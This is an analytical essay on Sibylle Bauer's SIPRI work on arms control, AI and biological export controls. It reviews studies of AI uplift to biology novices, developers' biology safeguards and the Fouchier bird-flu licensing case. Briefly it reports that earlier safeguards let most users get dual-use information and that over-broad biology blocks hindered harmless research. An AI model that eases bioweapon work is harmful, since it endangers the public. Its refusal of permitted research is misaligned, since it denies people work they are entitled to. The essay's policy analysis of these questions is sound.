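# Sibylle Bauer on Converging Technologies, AI and Biological Export Controls

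## Sibylle Bauer's work at SIPRI and her case for changing arms control

Sibylle Bauer is a German political scientist who directs research on armament and disarmament at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She specialises in export controls, the rules that require companies and researchers to get a government licence before they send sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. Two of her works bear on AI and biological weapons. *Bio Plus X* (March 2019), which she wrote with her SIPRI colleagues Kolja Brockmann (the lead author) and Vincent Boulanin, examines how AI, 3D printing and robotics combine with biology. Her July 2020 essay, which she wrote alone, discusses why new technologies strain arms control.

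Bauer came to the subject by an unusual route, the administration of the arms trade. According to SIPRI's biography of her, *Dr Sibylle Bauer*, she took her doctorate in political science at the Free University of Brussels and the Free University of Berlin and joined SIPRI in 2003. She later managed its programme on dual-use and arms trade control, where she designed and ran capacity-building work in Europe and South East Asia. In this field that usually means helping ministries draft laws and training the licensing and customs officers who apply them. Of the thirteen external publications listed in the biography, twelve deal with arms exports, export controls or European arms policy, including a comparison of how EU countries punish violations. Only the 2020 essay is about new technologies as such. Her background shows in that essay, where she takes export control as a model that other treaties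 might copy.

Bauer was Director of Studies by February 2019, when she spoke at the Munich Security Conference on a panel with the American and Russian officials responsible for arms control. SIPRI (2019) reported that she argued there for innovation in arms control, "strategic empathy" and respect for treaties. The essay a year later makes the same arguments. SIPRI (2026) named her as both Director of Studies and chair of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium when she closed the consortium's annual conference in Brussels on 10 November 2026. Six research institutes jointly run the consortium, which coordinates a wider network of European think tanks working on weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms.

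### What her directorship covers

Sweden set up SIPRI in 1966 as an independent institute. It works from open sources, and governments and journalists know it best for its figures on military spending and arms transfers. Bauer's area covers this statistical work, along with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the control of arms and dual-use trade, and emerging technologies. The work on emerging technologies covers AI, autonomy in weapons, quantum technology and cybersecurity. SIPRI's *Emerging military and security technologies* also includes a separate line of research on "technology convergence", meaning technologies that move closer together and interact without necessarily merging.

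Much of the recent output concerns military AI. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn that companies invited into international talks for their technical knowledge can end up steering the result, even where governments keep the formal power to decide. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, traces a year of UN negotiations on the subject. Bauer directs the area in which these researchers work, but that is not evidence that she shares their conclusions.

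### Some terms of weapons control

Dual-use items are goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A fermenter is a standard example because it can grow cells for a vaccine or bacteria for a weapon. Governments do not want to ban such items, so they use export controls. The seller must apply for a licence, and an official looks at who is buying and why.

Exporters consult a control list, the official list of items that require a licence, to find out whether they need one. The entries are usually defined by technical parameters. For fermenters, the commonly used threshold is a capacity of 20 litres, so most small laboratory equipment does not need a licence. Such a list works well for objects with measurable properties but less well for intangible transfers, in which controlled software or knowledge crosses a border by email, cloud access or teaching, with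 no physical shipment for customs to inspect.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. SIPRI often abbreviates it as BTWC, with a T for toxins. The convention has no inspectorate to check whether members comply. The Australia Group is an informal group of states that agree on common control lists for items relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Its decisions become binding only when each member writes them into its own law.

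### The argument of the 2020 essay

Bauer (2020) wrote *New technologies and armament* for the Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch foreign-affairs magazine, at a bad time for arms control. The treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles had ended the summer before, and the United States had just announced that it would leave the Open Skies agreement on observation flights. She asks how much technology added to the trouble, and argues that the remedy is both to make new rules and to adjust old ones.

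Bauer first argues that the label "emerging" is of little use to diplomats, since AI dates from the 1950s. Arms control needs to consider when a military use emerges. She suggests borrowing a scale that arms controllers rarely consult, the Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to rate from 1 to 9 how far something has moved from basic research towards a working system.

The first of Bauer's five claims is that technology blurs the pairs of categories on which the rules rest: war and peace, civilian and military, offensive and defensive, conventional and nuclear. When a cyberattack does serious damage between two countries that are not at war, lawyers have to ask whether the laws of armed conflict apply. If a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the country it is flying towards cannot tell which is coming. Bauer writes that new scenarios make the law harder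 to interpret but do not fundamentally change which law applies.

Bauer's next claim, and the one that leads most directly to biology, is that technologies interact while separate institutions govern them. Nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons each have their own treaties, meetings and ministry desks, and universities reward specialists who stay inside one faculty. Her example is a gene sequence, which one laboratory can send abroad as a digital file and another can use to build a living organism. AI makes the growing stores of such data easier to exploit. The risk falls under biology, cybersecurity and AI at once, so each office can reasonably assume that another is handling it. *Bio Plus X* examines this combination in detail.

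Later events support this claim. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and limited it to non-military uses, and Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation inside the UN between military and civilian AI. Yet the same general-purpose model can have both kinds of use. Still, separate categories have some advantages, which Bauer says little about. Negotiators can define a chemical weapon, count the stocks and train inspectors to recognise the equipment. It is much less clear what inspectors would check if an agreement covered "interactions between technologies".

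Bauer also argues that the relevant knowledge has spread to more countries and to different kinds of people. Companies and universities now do much of the important work, and do-it-yourself biology and computing communities matter too. Governments therefore have to involve people who have never thought of themselves as part of arms control, but without scaring them off, since heavy-handed rules can discourage peaceful research. Bauer acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it, and it recurs throughout her writing on export controls and biology.

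Her fourth claim is that people both overestimate and underestimate the effect of faster technological change, and that the changing relation between humans and machines may matter more. She includes here bias in the design and training of AI, and the difficulty of predicting the behavior of complex software whose workings nobody can easily see. Her fifth claim is that technology can also strengthen arms control. Satellite images already help to verify agreements, drones could let inspectors examine suspected chemical attacks in a war zone such as Syria, and blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared ledger, might help to track licensed exports. She does not assess how well any of these works.

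### The illusion of human control

As part of its fourth claim, the essay suggests that one could speak "provocatively" of an "illusion of human control" when a person receives so much information, or such complex information, and has so little time that they cannot give a considered response. An invented case shows how overload and haste combine.

Suppose a program that merges satellite and radar signals tells an official, with 95 per cent confidence, that a missile is on its way. The missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting and classifying it takes 3 minutes, reaching and briefing the official takes 5, and sending an order and carrying it out takes 7, which leaves 15 minutes to think. If the missile were faster, or fired from closer by, and arrived in 18 minutes, the fixed steps would still take 15 and the official would have only 3 minutes to think. Flight time would fall by 40 per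 cent but thinking time by 80 per cent, because all the lost minutes would come out of thinking time.

The official cannot check the program's report in 3 minutes. There are many thousands of raw readings, and the program does not set out its reasoning in a form that anyone could check so fast. Calling another radar station, or asking whether the supposed attacker has any motive this week, would also take too long. The official can still answer yes or no, and the record will show that a human decided, but the official can only repeat what the program reported or guess that it is wrong.

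In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. His judgement depended on knowledge from outside the system and on having a few minutes to use it. Bauer does not mention Petrov, but this is the sort of judgement she means when she warns of a shift away from "contextual decision-making".

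One objection is that better software could give officials more time. If the program classifies the missile in 1 minute instead of 3, the official gains 2 minutes. Several governments made a broader version of this argument to the UN secretary-general in 2025, when they listed greater speed, better precision and fewer errors among the benefits of military AI. The objection partly answers the concern about haste, provided that commanders use the saved time to think rather than to respond faster. It does little about overload, since a quicker verdict is no easier to check. Bauer also grants that the time for deciding on a nuclear response was arguably always too short for proper reflection. Her claim is therefore that technology makes an old problem worse, though her short essay has no measurements to establish how much worse.

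Officials have since voiced the same worry. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that the margin for human judgement was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He added that AI is entering so many tasks, including early warning and reconnaissance, that it is hard to say at which point people lose control. His point is close to Bauer's. If people lose control gradually, it is hard to identify a single purchase or upgrade that should be refused.

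### What Bauer would change

Her most direct remedy is to slow decisions down, or *Entschleunigung*, as she calls it in German. She wants crisis management to give people more time to intervene, and cites proposals to ban nuclear-armed cruise missiles as an example. She does not explain the reasoning, but presumably an official who sees a cruise missile coming could more safely wait for more information if none carried nuclear warheads. The ban would not require any change to the warning software.

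Her second remedy is strategic empathy, the ability to see a situation as the other side sees it. She wants governments to practise it through regional security dialogues at many levels, and she values the old treaties partly because they already force people to do so. Inspectors from each side visit the other's bases, officials meet on a fixed schedule, and these contacts continue when presidents stop talking. In the invented case above, an official who had spent years in such meetings might know that the other side holds an exercise every autumn, which is the kind of context the screen leaves out.

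Bauer's most ambitious proposal is to base arms control rules on principles that cut across all weapons and technologies, such as human control or the protection of civilians. Most agreements now start from a particular weapon or technology. A rule that no weapon may operate beyond human control would apply to drones, missiles and weapons nobody has built yet, so negotiators would not need to reopen the text with each invention. Export law already has something similar in catch-all controls, which can cover an item because of its intended use even if no list names it. Her softer proposals are codes of conduct for scientists, companies and do-it-yourself researchers, and wider use of the legal reviews that some states must carry out before they adopt a new weapon.

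Negotiators in Geneva have in effect been testing human control as an organising principle in their talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. In 2025 most states there endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", Bruun and colleagues report. States still disagreed about what the principle obliged them to do. Austria and Pakistan held that the existing laws of war already require such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance but not a legal requirement. India and Israel doubted whether it should apply at every stage from design to use. The shared wording is some progress, and 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. But Bauer's proposal seems to shift the old dispute to what human control requires more than it settles it.

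### Great-power rivalry, and where military AI governance stands in 2026

A sceptic could accept all five of Bauer's claims and still argue that she has focused on the wrong obstacle to arms control. On this view, arms control fails because powerful states expect to gain more from a weapon than from a rule against it, and reorganising ministries or treaties will not change that. If the United States, Russia and China wanted limits on military AI, they could agree on them now in existing institutions.

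Bauer concedes much of this at the outset. She writes that the partial collapse of arms control "can be attributed to ongoing Great Power competition", regardless of the new technologies. She claims that technology also affects how well arms control instruments work. Her argument is narrower than its tone sometimes suggests, because better-designed rules help only once the main powers are willing to have rules at all.

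The record since then mostly favours the sceptic. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. China abstained, and Russia and the United States voted against, although the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a separate resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore institute RSIS. The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in Spain in February 2026 and produced a non-binding document, which neither China nor the United States endorsed. Both had endorsed the first summit document in 2023, but only the United States had endorsed the second. A later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 states, compared with more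 than 60 for the 2024 document.

The Geneva talks were meant to reach a decision in November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that they ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

One detail of those talks does support Bauer's case: they take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement the rest want. There are ways around this design flaw. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions moved their negotiations outside the UN and finished treaties in 1997 and 2008, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Changing the forum lets willing states bind themselves but leaves the largest arsenals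 unchanged.

Her case is stronger where rivals fear the same thing. Bauer names accidents, miscalculation, terrorism and cyber vulnerabilities as possible common ground. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on a shared fear of this kind when they set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Something similar may be starting with AI. Geiss told reporters that all five major nuclear powers have helped to fund a new UNIDIR centre on AI, peace and security, and he pointed to a proposal for an alert system between China and the United States for dangerous AI incidents. On 30 October 2026, a committee of the General Assembly voted to hold structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, though states have yet to agree on what the dialogues should produce.

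## How AI, 3D printing and robotics could affect biological weapons

A year before her essay, Bauer co-wrote *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), a detailed study of how the interaction of biology with 3D printing, AI and robotics affects the risk of biological weapons. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the work. The authors discussed the idea at a session of the Stockholm Security Conference in September 2018, interviewed officials and technical experts, and drew on briefing papers by four outside specialists, including the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos. They ran no experiments, so their risk ratings are informed judgements.

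Brockmann worked on dual-use and arms trade control, and Boulanin led SIPRI's research on emerging military technologies. SIPRI (2019) reported that the three presented the study on 15 March 2019 at a conference in the German Foreign Office in Berlin, where Bauer then moderated the session on biotechnologies. In the press release, SIPRI's *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), Brockmann and Boulanin spoke about the technologies and Bauer about institutions. She complained that treaties and ministries "do not correspond to today's technical realities". The technical findings are the joint work of all three.

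Some experts reserve "convergence" for technologies that merge into a new discipline. Brockmann and colleagues use SIPRI's looser sense, which requires no merger, and describe convergence as a spectrum. Chemistry and biology already overlap heavily, while 3D printing and biology meet only in particular applications, such as bioprinting, in which a machine lays down living cells to build tissue. If convergence is a matter of degree, asking which application makes which step easier, and for whom, is more useful to an official than a general warning about "AI and biology".

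### 3D printing

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. Brockmann and colleagues considered three uses that might help a weapons programme: printing laboratory equipment, printing tissue on which to test an agent, and printing parts for drones. In each case they found an easier alternative. Much of the equipment is sold online with few controls. Testing on animals takes more common skills than those needed for bioprinting. The relevant drone parts are simple enough to obtain without a printer. Printing also takes more skill than it appears to, because someone has to prepare the file, choose the settings and finish the part. Brockmann and colleagues therefore saw only a moderate risk, though they noted that a digital file can cross a border without passing through customs.

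This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the other routes staying easy. If governments made laboratory equipment harder to buy, printing it would become more attractive. The authors also mention that a printer could help hide a weapons programme.

### Artificial intelligence

The most dramatic of the AI risks in *Bio Plus X* is a weapon that harms only certain people, selected by their genes or the state of their immune systems. The US National Academies of Sciences wrote in 2018 that this idea, long dismissed as implausible, might become more feasible as genetic and health data accumulated. Brockmann and colleagues did not consider the risk urgent. They replied that only a well-funded and determined actor could attempt it, and that there are simpler ways to kill a particular person.

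They took more seriously the possibility that machine learning could help someone find changes that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. But they argued that turning genetic information into a viable virus still takes a facility and a good deal of expertise, and that producing it in quantity takes more of both. They judged that most terrorist groups lack that expertise and would struggle to get it.

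The remaining concern was theft from companies that hold genetic and health records, often in cloud storage, and are attractive targets for hackers. The authors described hardly any barriers to stealing the data, and wrote that companies and governments had barely begun to treat it as a biosecurity matter. Thieves could easily use the data for fraud or extortion, but the danger is limited mainly because a weapon based on stolen genomes would take the same money and expertise as any other genetically targeted weapon.

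AI could also help defend against biological weapons, by detecting outbreaks sooner or showing that an organism had been engineered. But Ralf Trapp, a consultant on chemical and biological weapons whom the authors consulted, thought that the UN Security Council might not accept an AI program's finding in an investigation that a state had used a biological weapon if nobody could follow how the program reached it.

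### Robotics

Laboratory robots can work day and night and repeat a procedure exactly, so researchers can test far more variants in far less time. Some companies also run cloud laboratories, which customers operate over the internet. One American provider's robots could already perform more than 60 kinds of task when the authors wrote. A malicious customer would need less equipment and fewer trained people. But the providers required customers to have a formal affiliation with a company or university, which ruled out full anonymity, and customers still had to know what to order.

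The other worry was that attackers might use cheap commercial drones to spread disease among people, crops or livestock. The authors knew of no case of anyone dispersing a weaponised agent this way. They held that preparing the agent would remain difficult however easy drones became to buy.

*Bio Plus X* mostly examines the pairings one at a time, which makes it easy to miss how they affect each other. Laboratory work is the obstacle to using an AI-generated design, but robots can increasingly do that work. AI might also supply the knowledge of what to ask for, which is the obstacle to misusing a robotic laboratory. Brockmann and colleagues hint at this when they mention cloud laboratories in their discussion of AI, but they do not estimate the combined effect. This seems to me the study's largest gap, since its subject is convergence.

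### Four shared problems and a warning

Brockmann and colleagues found four problems common to AI, 3D printing and robotics. These technologies can automate steps that used to require a trained person, and they could allow more selective attacks. They also rely on digital information that an intruder could steal or alter. Private companies develop them, mainly for civilian customers, so governments have less control over them than they had over earlier strategic industries.

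*Bio Plus X* then warned that the effect on biological weapons "should not be exaggerated", because automation simplifies only some of the steps and most actors still lacked the expertise needed to exploit the technologies. If AI can supply that expertise, most of this reassurance weakens.

### Does a lack of expertise still stop most people?

Much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, few people could learn to ride a bicycle from even a good description.

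The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some support to the view that this barrier will hold. In the early 1990s the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon before it turned to nerve gas. AI may also help less than its test scores suggest, because its advice depends on what the user notices and mentions, and a beginner often cannot tell which details matter or whether an answer is wrong.

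Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue the opposite in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They work with SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, and they say the term "tacit knowledge" groups together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills, which are common. American universities, for example, awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers and a stocked laboratory, though, so the figure is not evidence of how far a person could get with only a chatbot for help.

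### Trials with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The developers' safety filters were off, and participants were trained only in safety and the general use of AI.

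| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate that forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual completion of the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success in growing cells, one of the tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost everyone failed to complete the workflow, and AI made no significant difference. That supports Brockmann and colleagues. But the number who succeeded differed by only one person between the two groups, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the workflow, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate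 steps. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if the hard part is something people need to see.

Some of the failures had little to do with manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task that began with planning on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key planning choice right, of whom only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had worked from a plan that could succeed. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models had contributed to many of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026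 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

That seriously weakens the reassuring reading of the trial but does not refute it. The 29 may have been the more capable participants to begin with, and 17 of them failed even with a workable plan.

AI had a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on difficult biology problems. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study had only 57 participants, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so I would not rely heavily on the comparison with experts.

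The AI models often scored higher on their own than the beginners who used them, which suggests that people were not yet using the models as effectively as they could.

### Newer models and design tools

The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and the main evidence on newer models comes from their developers. In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic judged that its strongest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Jia and colleagues make much the same distinction.

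Anthropic reached the same verdict on novel weapons in November, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company had set teams of experts open-ended research problems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such documents, agreed with the verdict but asked what score would have changed it. The question is fair, because without a stated number the company has a lot of room to interpret its own results.

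OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers put its score on a virology test at about 61 per cent, only about three points above an earlier GPT-6 model. Human experts scored 21.6 per cent. OpenAI also asked two specialists in pandemic science to try to get new threat ideas from a version without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

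Biological design tools are AI systems that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Until recently, they were mostly specialised programs for skilled users. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could do some of this design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the designed proteins attached to their intended targets in five cases. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra could also rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, sometimes with better results than the originals. A protein that binds to a target is far from being a pathogen, and such proteins are useful in medicine. But design now takes less specialist skill than it did, so the difficulty of laboratory work has become a more important barrier to misuse.

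### What has aged since 2019

Brockmann and colleagues described AI systems as brittle, reliable only for the task and setting their makers had intended. That description is out of date, since a single model now answers virology questions, writes software and designs proteins. They also thought that only access to experts and data limited who could advance AI, and that a student might make a breakthrough from a bedroom. They left out computing power, and only a few companies can now afford as much of it as leading models require.

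The role of AI has also changed, though less obviously. *Bio Plus X* treats AI chiefly as a tool for analysing data, with the user supplying the expertise. It does not examine a system that explains a procedure to a beginner and answers follow-up questions for eight weeks. Its warning that machine learning can fail in unforeseen ways has held up better, as some participants in 2025 followed bad advice from AI.

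SIPRI itself soon saw that the study was becoming outdated. In January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, it gathered more than 25 experts to discuss biological risks. "Much has changed in the short period since 2019," SIPRI (2023) wrote afterwards, giving the speed of Covid-19 vaccine development as its example.

The 2019 claim about expertise still looks right for novel weapons. It also held for complete beginners in mid-2025, but partly because the models gave poor advice, and their advice is improving. The claim is weakest for people with some training who want to make a known weapon, where Anthropic's own assessment is evidence against it.

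### Safeguards, and the people they have caught

Developers have responded by restricting what their models will do. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations must apply for access. The restrictions also hinder legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the bar on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Earlier safeguards did little to stop users from getting dual-use information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in doing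 so.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company described five cases, all involving scientists, and Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required it to act. Most of the argument about tacit knowledge concerns beginners, but a trained scientist already has much of that knowledge, and a trial with novices cannot measure how much AI would add to what a scientist knows.

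## What export controls can and cannot do about AI and biology

If the scientists whom Anthropic blocked had worked outside the EU and ordered a large fermenter from a European supplier, the supplier would have needed a government licence. Bauer's most detailed proposals are about export controls, but these controls work less well for information than for equipment, and much of what matters in AI and biology is information.

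### How a licence decision works

An exporter first checks whether the item is on the control list. EU countries share one list, which combines those of the Australia Group and similar groups for nuclear, missile and conventional military technology. Software and technical information are harder to classify than machines. A program is controlled if the list names it or if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technical information is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put it on the list. Kolja Brockmann notes in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI that countries differ in how strictly they read "specially designed".

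The exporter then checks whether an exemption applies. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt, but these exemptions never cover machines or microbes. EU law defines basic scientific research as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a practical goal.

An item that is not on the list may still need a licence under a catch-all control. Bauer and Bromley (2016) describe the EU's rules in *The Dual-Use Export Control Policy Review*. The authorities can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence because the item may end up in a weapons programme. An exporter who knows of such a use has to notify the authorities, and each government can extend this duty to exporters who have grounds to suspect it. Officials assessing an application also consider the risk that someone will divert the item.

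Suppose a German company wants to sell a bioprinter to a private clinic outside the EU. Brockmann and colleagues found no dedicated control on bioprinters in 2019, and this example assumes Germany has not added one since. The printer might still contain a listed part, such as a laser that governments control because of its use in conventional weapons. If it does not, the company can ship it without a licence unless someone has information about the clinic that triggers the catch-all control. For example, if an intelligence service has linked the clinic to a weapons programme, the licensing office can demand an application and refuse it. If nobody has made that link, the company can export the printer legally.

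Now suppose the company wants to send a foreign customer the weights of a protein-design AI model it has built. The weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned. A general protein-design model has so many uses that it would probably not count as "specially designed" for anything on the list. Brockmann suggests looking at the training data. The more carefully someone has selected and labelled the data for a purpose, the easier it is to tell what the model is for. If the company had trained a version further on data about one listed pathogen, that version would be more likely to need a licence. The catch-all control would apply as it did to the bioprinter. But if anyone could already download the weights online, the public-domain exemption would probably cover them, and there would be no particular customer to suspect.

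Governments also apply catch-all controls differently, though Bauer and Bromley had only anecdotal evidence of this. In one clear example, when officials have no concerns about an unlisted item, some countries issue a licence and others tell the exporter that none is needed. In 2016, EU governments told each other about refusals but not about these cases, so they had little chance to learn which exports the others considered harmless.

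### Data, audits and outreach

Bauer and Bromley wrote while the European Commission was reviewing the EU's 2009 dual-use rules. One of their main concerns was intangible transfers, which they called "incredibly difficult to detect". A large company may make many such transfers in a day, often between its own offices. *Bio Plus X* gives biological examples, such as a customer sending genetic data to a cloud laboratory abroad or a scientist sharing sensitive knowledge in a lecture.

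*Bio Plus X* also acknowledges that export controls always lag behind technology. In a fast-moving field, the technical parameters in a list entry may not stay useful for long, which is partly why catch-all controls exist.

Bauer proposes checking exporters as well as parcels. She and Bromley wanted customs services to assign more staff to company audits and learn how to screen computers and emails as part of them. *Bio Plus X* proposed sector-specific audits, for example of companies that make DNA to order. In her 2020 essay, Bauer wrote that electronic transfers require "fundamental changes" to enforcement. Brockmann's 2026 analysis still describes specialised audits and digital forensics as the way to detect violations involving AI, so her diagnosis has held up. But this kind of enforcement is harder to fund. Britain's export control office shrank from 146 staff to 115 between 2003 and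 2006, and lost more after 2008.

Officials also have to find the exporters. In the nuclear and missile fields these are mostly companies, but in biology many are people who work in universities, research institutes and hospitals, and some are amateurs. Few of these people think of an email to a colleague as an export. Bauer and Bromley reported that only a handful of European universities had guidelines or internal compliance procedures, and thought that academics probably applied for very few licences.

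There has been some progress since. In 2021 the EU replaced its dual-use regulation and published guidance for research organisations. Bauer's SIPRI colleague Héau (2025), in *The EU Research Security Initiative*, found that the guidance led more universities to set up compliance programmes. But awareness remained uneven and was probably lowest in newer fields such as AI. This is a problem because people who train biological AI models may come from computer science and may never have dealt with a listed pathogen.

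Weapons programmes have often obtained equipment by deceiving honest suppliers, and training can make suppliers harder to deceive by teaching them the warning signs. Audits and training only reach honest people, however, because someone who means to help a weapons programme will not use a work email account or attend the training.

*Bio Plus X* raises the more practical objection that export controls can delay diagnostic equipment during an outbreak unless a government has emergency procedures. Laboratories also routinely send each other samples across borders, and Héau reports that a licensing decision can take from several days to several months, which could be far too long in an epidemic. One remedy is a general licence, which lets an exporter make many low-risk shipments without applying each time. Bauer and Bromley saw general licences as a way to free officials for the risky cases.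 However, these licences move the checking to after the shipment, so they depend on the same auditors.

### The Dutch bird flu case

The sharpest conflict between export controls and academic freedom began in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had both studied whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Some experts feared the papers would help someone make a weapon, while others thought health officials needed the findings to prepare for a pandemic.

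The Dutch authorities told Fouchier that he needed an export licence. H5N1 was on the EU control list, and they regarded his manuscript as controlled technical information being sent to an American journal. *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* (Charatsis, 2015) reports that Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

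Fouchier went to court anyway, over the principle. He argued that his work was basic research and that it was in the public domain because it relied on published methods. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical aims, whatever the purpose of the whole project, and that known methods had produced new results. In September 2013 a district court agreed with the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the main purpose of the regulation was to stop the spread of weapons. The judges accepted that licensing could delay science but gave priority to security.

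The Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that judgment in June 2015 without deciding who was right. Kanetake explains in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* that the appeal judges held the lower court should not have heard the claim, because Fouchier had received his licence without conditions and so had suffered no damage. The case therefore left no ruling in force on where basic research ends.

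The United States government consulted a biosecurity advisory board about both papers rather than using export controls. In late 2011 the board recommended publishing them without certain details. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 found such cuts unworkable and urged full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper and, by 12 votes to 6, of Fouchier's after some clarifications. American export rules also exempt a broader range of research, including applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Brockmann and colleagues add that the two papers differed in substance, which may explain some of the difference in treatment.

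The Dutch licence delayed Fouchier's paper by only three days, and the paper came out in full, so this hardly amounted to censorship. But the European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. If each paper needed a licence, some scientists might choose other subjects, a chilling effect that Bauer says arms controllers must address.

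Charatsis raises the more basic problem that licensing officers want to know who will receive an item, but anyone can read a published paper. It is unclear who the exporter is once a journal editor forwards the manuscript to reviewers in other countries. Licensing also came late, because Fouchier had finished the experiments and announced his findings at a conference in September 2011, seven months before he applied.

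Questions at the funding stage would come earlier than export controls, and *Bio Plus X* recommends asking them more widely. Several British funders changed their application forms in 2005 to include such questions. To reduce the legal uncertainty, Bauer and Bromley wanted detailed EU guidance on terms such as "basic scientific research" and "public domain". In May 2024, EU governments were still asking the Commission for help interpreting the rules on intangible transfers.

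### How to know what a buyer will do

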